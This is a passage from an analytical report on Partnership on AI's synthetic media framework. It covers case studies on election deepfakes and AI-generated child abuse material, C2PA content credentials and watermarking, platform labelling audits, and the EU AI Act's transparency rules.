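Context only works if somebody looks at it, and Meta's figures suggest that very few people will. It may still be worth providing, because one reporter who opens the history of the darkened portrait can tell others what it shows. But this makes context more useful for checking pictures people already suspect than for protecting people as they scroll.

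### A burning flag and a messaging tool

In May 2024, weeks before South Africa's general election, the leading opposition party released an advertisement that showed a computer-generated national flag burning. Voters were outraged, and the president called the video treasonous. Code for Africa, which analysed the case, wants full disclosure of all AI-generated or AI-edited content and better training for newsrooms. It argues that audiences should not bear the burden of interpretation.

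Partnership on AI thinks a label could have reduced the backlash and kept attention on the party's message that life would get worse under the ruling party. This seems doubtful, because people can object to a party burning the flag on screen even if they know no real flag burned. Labelling every AI edit would also bring back the problem Meta had with "Made with AI".

Meedan worked with three regional organisations to study harmful content about women in South Asia. They used Check, Meedan's tool that lets people on messaging apps send in suspicious material for others to identify and debunk. They found that some of the content was partly synthetic. PAI comments that direct disclosure could have helped the researchers recognise it sooner. That is true, but people who make such content to attack women have little reason to label it. Meedan's other proposals do not rely on their cooperation.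 It wants platforms to give researchers more data and set up local channels where community groups can report harmful material quickly.

### Child sexual abuse material

Labels do the least to prevent harm from AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt (2024), in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, explain that the material is harmful whether or not anyone believes it is real, because creating it is already an abuse. The two Stanford researchers describe a school in Beverly Hills where pupils made and shared fake nude pictures of 16 classmates. The pupils probably wanted to humiliate their classmates, so they had no incentive to admit that the pictures were fake. In a Wisconsin case, prosecutors alleged that a man sent AI-generated abuse images to a 15-year-old boy and told him how they had been made, which did not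 protect the boy from harm.

The researchers still want builders to mark such images, at least those that involve children, to help investigators. Police and platform safety teams have limited time to find children who are in danger now, and recognising synthetic images quickly would help them set priorities.

Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024) examines when someone could have prevented the harm caused with version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in October 2022. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found abuse images in its training data. Thorn reports that models based on it remained the most popular way to produce such images in offender communities. In Thorn's samples from these communities, photorealistic AI images made up only about 1% of the abuse files, but the share of AI images that looked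 photorealistic had risen from 66% to 82.8%, which makes it harder to identify real victims.

Thorn asks developers to find, report and remove abuse images before training, and to avoid training one model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. It asks hosting sites to take down models trained on abuse images until someone rebuilds them without those images. Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face in 2024 after the researcher David Evan Harris contacted some of the organisations involved, but other sites kept it. PAI's framework contained no guidance for builders on any of this. Daniel Leufer of Access Now had pointed out on the day the framework launched that it did not cover training data.

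Even careful developers could not have solved the whole problem, because hobbyists had altered the model further. Thorn also notes that hosting companies have a financial incentive to keep popular models available. It concludes that some organisations will never volunteer and others will not keep their commitments, so "accountability will require legislation".

The EU has since banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It targets the tool, as Thorn had urged, and does not rely on labels. Regulators will probably find the ban easier to enforce against an app on sale than against a model that somebody has already downloaded.

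### PAI's recommendations

With the November 2024 cases, Partnership on AI (2024) urged policymakers and practitioners to do five things:

1. Define more clearly which uses of AI are material.
2. Support detailed context for all media.
3. Standardise what platforms disclose and the symbols they use, for instance through Content Credentials, the public name for C2PA's provenance records.
4. Fund and coordinate public education about AI and information.
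5. Combine labels with measures that prevent harm earlier, especially when companies develop, deploy and host models.

The fifth recommendation came from the Thorn and Stanford cases. It is the clearest sign that the case studies changed PAI's views, because the framework had relied heavily on disclosure.

A year later, Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) grouped its advice under seven themes. Much of it repeats the five recommendations, but some is new. Builders and distributors should review their policies every quarter and test how different groups of people understand labels. Companies should have dedicated teams for elections and child abuse material, and builders should keep abuse images out of training data. PAI also asks governments to consider strict disclosure rules for synthetic media in elections, with a way to debunk fakes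 during the silent period before a vote, which is when the fake recording in Slovakia spread.

PAI now recommends regular compliance reports, appeal procedures and internal audits, and suggests that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. These measures would make a voluntary policy much easier to check. But PAI had ruled out auditing its own supporters, and it does not name anyone else to audit them.

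### Whether the scheme bound anyone

PAI had no power to make supporters follow the twenty practices. Leibowicz and Cardona write that PAI was open about this, and that it could enforce only the duty to provide a case study. They accept that technology companies often promote voluntary rules to hold off regulation. They defend the scheme by arguing that no law was keeping pace with synthetic media, that companies wanted guidance, and that published cases would give legislators tested ideas and give civil society something to hold companies to.

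All eighteen supporters delivered a case study, which is more than many voluntary pledges achieve. But a company could meet this requirement by describing a policy it already had.

For a study published in February 2025, Leibowicz interviewed 23 people about voluntary rules, for an hour each. Thirteen came from organisations involved in the framework or the Deepfake Detection Challenge: seven from industry, three from the media and three from civil society. The other ten were policymakers in North America and Europe who had not taken part in either.

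Those who saw value in voluntary rules said an independent body can act faster than a government, bring organisations to a common position and supply ideas for later laws. Some policymakers agreed that well-timed guidance helps them. A civil society participant thought PAI was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy" but had "just enough distance" from it, because PAI would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry.

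Others were scathing about voluntary commitments. One policymaker called them "all bogus" and joked that companies send Valentine's cards to NIST, the US standards agency, because nobody enforces its guidelines. An industry participant who had worked on such commitments said they "are not effective at motivating action of any kind" and mainly help outsiders understand why companies sign up.

Leibowicz was a full-time PAI employee when she did the research, had led both projects and knew several of the interviewees professionally. She discloses all this, and says that she worked in her own time and that PAI had no editorial control. She brought in the policymakers partly because they might be more critical. The likely bias is still in PAI's favour, since people who join such projects tend to believe in them. The industry participant's verdict is more telling because it came from an insider,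 though a sample of 23 can't show how common the view is.

Critics, including Hany Farid at the launch, had raised similar doubts before. Access Now resigned from PAI in 2020, which Leibowicz cites as an example of frustration with PAI's closeness to industry. She replies that civil society groups make up most of PAI's membership and that many of them seek to work with companies. But a majority of members does not guarantee influence over what the companies do. A supporter giving up something profitable because of the framework would be better evidence of influence. CBC dropped its synthetic face, but it did so because of its own rules, not the framework.

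### The promised revisions

Partnership on AI (PAI) did not keep to its plan to revise *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* and collect new cases every year. In August 2026, the practices still matched those of February 2023, and PAI's site listed one case from each supporter. By then, PAI had ended the case collection "in its current format".

In March 2024, Leibowicz and Cardona listed six changes for future versions of the framework, based on the first cases. In October, PAI again promised updates, possibly including guidance for AI agents. When it published the last three cases, it said it would work the lessons into the framework "in the coming months". None of the six changes had reached the framework by August 2026, but the 2025 recommendations include something similar to each.

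| Change planned in March 2024 | Closest advice in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Use more than one disclosure mechanism | Adopt disclosure in several layers, such as Content Credentials |
| Develop standardised disclosure that works across systems | Standardise signals across platforms, with some freedom of design |
| Explain how to label different kinds of creative work | Develop creative methods, such as the halo in *Welcome to Chechnya* |
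| Give details on consent for the dead and missing | Consult next of kin, estates or advocacy groups |
| Advise on consent from real people whose images appear | Seek consent even when the data are public |
| Set clearer thresholds for when media are "synthetic enough" to label | Ask industry, researchers, civil society and policymakers to set thresholds |

The last row is the weakest, because PAI had promised its own guidance on which edits are material and a year later passed the job to everyone in the field. The other advice is useful, but it is not part of the framework. The eighteen organisations put their names to the 2023 text, while PAI describes the 2025 recommendations as its own, so a supporter can ignore them without going back on anything it endorsed.

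PAI has meanwhile turned towards AI systems that imitate people. Its 2025 recommendations end with a plan to study how more "person-like" systems will affect deception and communication. By that September, Partnership on AI (2025) was promoting a new programme, AI and Human Connection, on systems that people use for information but may also experience as companions.

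## Content provenance and C2PA, 2021 to 2026

PAI asked platforms to provide context about all media and gave Content Credentials as its example. A separate body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the standard behind them. Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, two years before PAI released its framework.

The C2PA standard specifies how software attaches and checks a provenance record, while the framework recommends how organisations should behave. Partnership on AI names C2PA in practices 5, 11 and 12 as one form of indirect disclosure, and in practice 16 as one way for broadcasters to build provenance systems. None of these practices requires C2PA, so a builder could use invisible watermarks instead.

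At least seven of the eighteen supporters belong to C2PA. Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and Truepic helped found it, and Google, Meta and OpenAI later joined its steering committee.

### How a Content Credential works

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a caterpillar on a leaf. If the generator supports C2PA, the picture gets its record and a viewer can check it as follows:

1. The generator writes statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and when.
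2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel would produce a different hash. The hash goes into the record and ties the statements to this particular file.
3. It signs the record with the company's secret key. A certificate links that key to the company's name.
4. The viewer's software computes the hash again, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature. A mismatch means that the picture or the record has changed since the company signed it.

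OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) gives the example of an AI-generated image of a caterpillar. When a user asks ChatGPT to add a Santa hat, the software updates the image's C2PA record to show both the original generation and the edit. If the user had added the hat in a program without C2PA support, the old record would no longer match the image, or the program might have removed the record.

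The user then uploads the picture to a social network. The platform may read the record, show a label and pass the record on with the picture, or it may strip the record when it compresses the file. Finally, a friend takes a screenshot. The phone creates a new file from the pixels on the screen, without the old metadata, so nobody who receives it can tell that the picture ever had a record.

A valid C2PA record proves who signed which statements and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the scene is real. A camera that supports C2PA could photograph a fake on a computer screen, and the signed date, place and camera model would all be accurate.

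OpenAI has argued that signed metadata produces no false positives. It is right that no one can forge its signature without its key, but people can still draw the wrong conclusion from a genuine signature. OpenAI explains in its help pages that a positive result from its checking tool means its tools generated or exported the file. The result does not show whether the content is accurate, whether it is in the right context, or who made it. A real photograph that someone only retouched in ChatGPT might therefore test positive, which would repeat the trouble Meta had with its "Made with AI" label.

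### OpenAI's three methods

In 2023, OpenAI compared metadata with an invisible watermark and a provenance classifier. The classifier is a model that estimates, without relying on an added mark, whether a picture came from a particular generator.

| Method | Durability | Public access | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Low: a screenshot removes it | Anyone with compatible software can read it | High: tool, date and edits |
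| Invisible watermark | Higher: it can survive screenshots and some edits | Depends on who may use the matching detector | Low: usually only the origin |
| Provenance classifier | Fairly high: there is no mark to strip, but some edits reduce accuracy | The builder decides | Lowest: an estimate of the origin |

OpenAI had already had problems with a classifier. In January 2023, after educators and others had been asking for help, it released a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. OpenAI stated the tool's limitations at release, but withdrew it in July because its accuracy was low and the company feared that people were relying on the results for consequential decisions despite the warnings.

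OpenAI chose a classifier as its first method for identifying images from DALL·E 3, its image generator. In its case study for PAI, OpenAI explained that metadata was too easy to remove and that determined users could evade watermarks. In OpenAI's early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate at identifying whether an unmodified image came from DALL·E, and it stayed over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping, resizing and compression.

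OpenAI did not release its DALL·E 3 image classifier to the public. It planned to start with trusted testers such as journalists, platforms and researchers, and in May 2024 it opened applications to research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits. More detailed results by then showed that the classifier recognised about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged less than about 0.5% of images made without AI. It also flagged 5–10% of images from other companies' generators.

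Even error rates that small matter at the scale of a platform. If a platform checked a million pictures, of which 10,000 came from DALL·E 3 and the rest involved no AI, the classifier would correctly flag about 9,800 and could wrongly flag up to 4,950, so about a third of its flags could be false. Restricting access to the classifier was therefore defensible, but it meant ordinary viewers could not use it. Because a classifier embeds nothing in the file, it does not count as indirect disclosure on a strict reading of practice 6.

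OpenAI complained that the framework gave no help with this choice. Practices 5 and 6 call for builders to provide disclosure but don't discuss the drawbacks of each method, and the framework doesn't specify who should have access to a detection tool. OpenAI asked whether it should prioritize accuracy and durability over openness. The complaint is fair, because Practice 8 calls for both durability and openness, and OpenAI had concluded that no existing method offered everything it wanted.

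In early 2024 OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to all DALL·E 3 images. Viewers could now check this metadata themselves, although screenshots still removed it. OpenAI joined C2PA's steering committee that May. It also joined Microsoft in a $2 million fund for public education about AI, which would support PAI and other organisations.

Two years later, on 19 May 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that the company's images would also carry SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. If a screenshot removes an image's metadata, the watermark may still identify OpenAI as the source, but not the image's history. OpenAI also released a preview of a public tool that checks for both metadata and watermarks. If it finds neither, the result is inconclusive, because metadata can be lost and watermarks can degrade. The tool recognises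 only OpenAI's own output, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' checkers.

### Adobe, Microsoft and Truepic

Adobe built both direct and indirect disclosure into Firefly, its family of image generators. Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, which also summarises Adobe's case, credits the framework's practice 5 with guiding this work. But Adobe had been developing C2PA for two years when the framework appeared, so it would very likely have added credentials anyway.

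Microsoft's case concerns what happens once the metadata reaches a platform. C2PA can deliver a signed history intact, but someone still has to summarise it in a few words that people understand. Engineers at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, had to decide which of C2PA's technical details would help users. They also found that subtle changes in wording could alter how people interpreted those details. In *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems*, Kahn (2024) used LinkedIn's experience as evidence for the claim in the title.

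Truepic used provenance records for genuine pictures. In March 2023, Truepic and Microsoft announced Project Providence, a pilot that combined Truepic's camera software with Microsoft's cloud storage to preserve a record of a picture's origin from capture to display and show viewers its time, date and location (Truepic, 2023). A team in Ukraine used the system to document damage to cultural heritage and infrastructure in Kyiv, Kharkiv, Chernihiv, Mykolaiv and Sumy, according to PetaPixel's *Truepic and Microsoft are Piloting a New Cloud-Based Photo Authentication Platform* (2023). The project later documented more than 500 attacks and supported prosecutors.

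Signed metadata works best for photographs taken as evidence. The people taking the pictures want to preserve the record, one system carries it from the camera to the archive, and prosecutors have a reason to check it. If a defendant dismisses a photograph of a ruined church as a deepfake, prosecutors can show when and where the camera took it. None of these conditions holds for a picture that strangers share on social media.

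### How often platforms label AI content

In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms that had promised to label synthetic media. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool. Pinterest, the only one of the five whose owner had not joined PAI's framework, did best with images, at 55%.

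Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the people behind C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the metadata internally without displaying it. PAI's Claire Leibowicz called for "rigorous verification" and said companies should not use complexity as "a shield for inaction". Her statement was stronger than anything in the framework, which required no outside checks.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit.

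The companies that make the generators were partly to blame. Meta did not seem to add Content Credentials to pictures and videos from meta.ai, even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models, so everything those three platforms missed must have come from Google's or Meta's tools. Labelling evidently can work when a developer marks its files consistently and a platform checks for the marks.

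These audits probably overstate the share of synthetic media that platforms label. Indicator used tools from large companies that had promised to mark their output, while people who want to deceive can choose a generator that adds no marks. The audits also measured only labels, so they cannot show how often a platform kept the underlying credential in the file.

### From a promise to a legal duty

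In July 2023 several AI companies, including OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House, promising "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" for AI-generated audio and images. The promise resembles practice 6 and has the same weakness, since it sets no standard for what counts as robust.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own name, to mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, who use the systems professionally, must visibly or audibly disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

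Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty, but the Commission allowed no extra time for the other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and it is too soon after the December deadline to know how strict they will be.

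The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, explains how companies can comply. It calls for providers to mark most audio, images and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They must test whether their marks survive compression, cropping and screenshots, and offer a free detector, though smaller firms may charge heavy users. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared tool or a public signal in the file that points to the right detector, so that people would not have to try one company's detector after another.

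According to the Code, detection without added marks was not mature enough to satisfy the law, so a provider could not rely on a classifier alone, as OpenAI first planned to do. The Code does not name C2PA among its marking techniques, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata. C2PA, which PAI offered as an example, has thus become hard for signatories to avoid.

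Five supporters of the framework are on the European Commission's (2026) list of signatories: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia. Companies that do not sign must still obey Article 50, and must show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

On 2 August, California also began requiring large providers to offer public detectors. Indicator and WITNESS then examined thirteen companies with enough users to fall under the law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

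### How the law compares with the framework

| Subject | PAI's framework | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Marking by builders | "Best efforts" (practice 6) | Legal duty; the Code asks for two layers on most media |
| Detection tools | Support research and make marks openly available (7, 8) | The Code requires signatories to offer a detector |
| Labels by creators | Everyone, including hobbyists (11) | Professional users only |
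| Platforms | Label what they confidently detect (12) and act on harmful content (18, 19) | No equivalent duty in Article 50; the Code encourages them to preserve metadata |
| Consent | Practices 10 and 17 | Left to other laws |
| Text | Outside the scope | Included |

For the film that puts a retired footballer's face on an actor, the start-up that sells the software must now mark its output, and the filmmaker must disclose the deepfake. Because the film is evidently fictional, he may do so in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work". This addresses Respeecher's concern about labels that interrupt a story more clearly than the framework did. But a viewer who uploads a forty-second clip for personal reasons has no duty to label it, and Article 50 does not require the platform to do so either. If the footballer never agreed to the use of her face, she has to rely on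 other laws.

The EU rules thus allow a platform to show a picture without a label even when the provider has embedded two marks in it. Indicator found many failures at this step. PAI's practices cover it, but only with voluntary commitments that several supporters' platforms were not keeping reliably.

The law is more specific about small edits than PAI, which left others to set a threshold. Article 50 exempts AI that only assists with standard editing from the marking duty, and the Commission's guidelines give examples of edits that qualify. The guidelines were published on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

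The EU AI Act has also changed what OpenAI does. By August 2024 OpenAI had developed a watermark for text but was still considering whether to use it. People could defeat it by translating or rewording the text, and OpenAI feared that it would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

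PAI's influence on the law is much harder to show. The European Commission says independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with companies, civil society groups and academics taking part, and does not mention PAI. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) confirms that the company, a supporter of PAI's framework, contributed to the Code, but attributes its expertise to its own years of work on provenance. Similarities between the framework and the Code are weak evidence of influence, because C2PA's founders were promoting signed provenance records before PAI began drafting.
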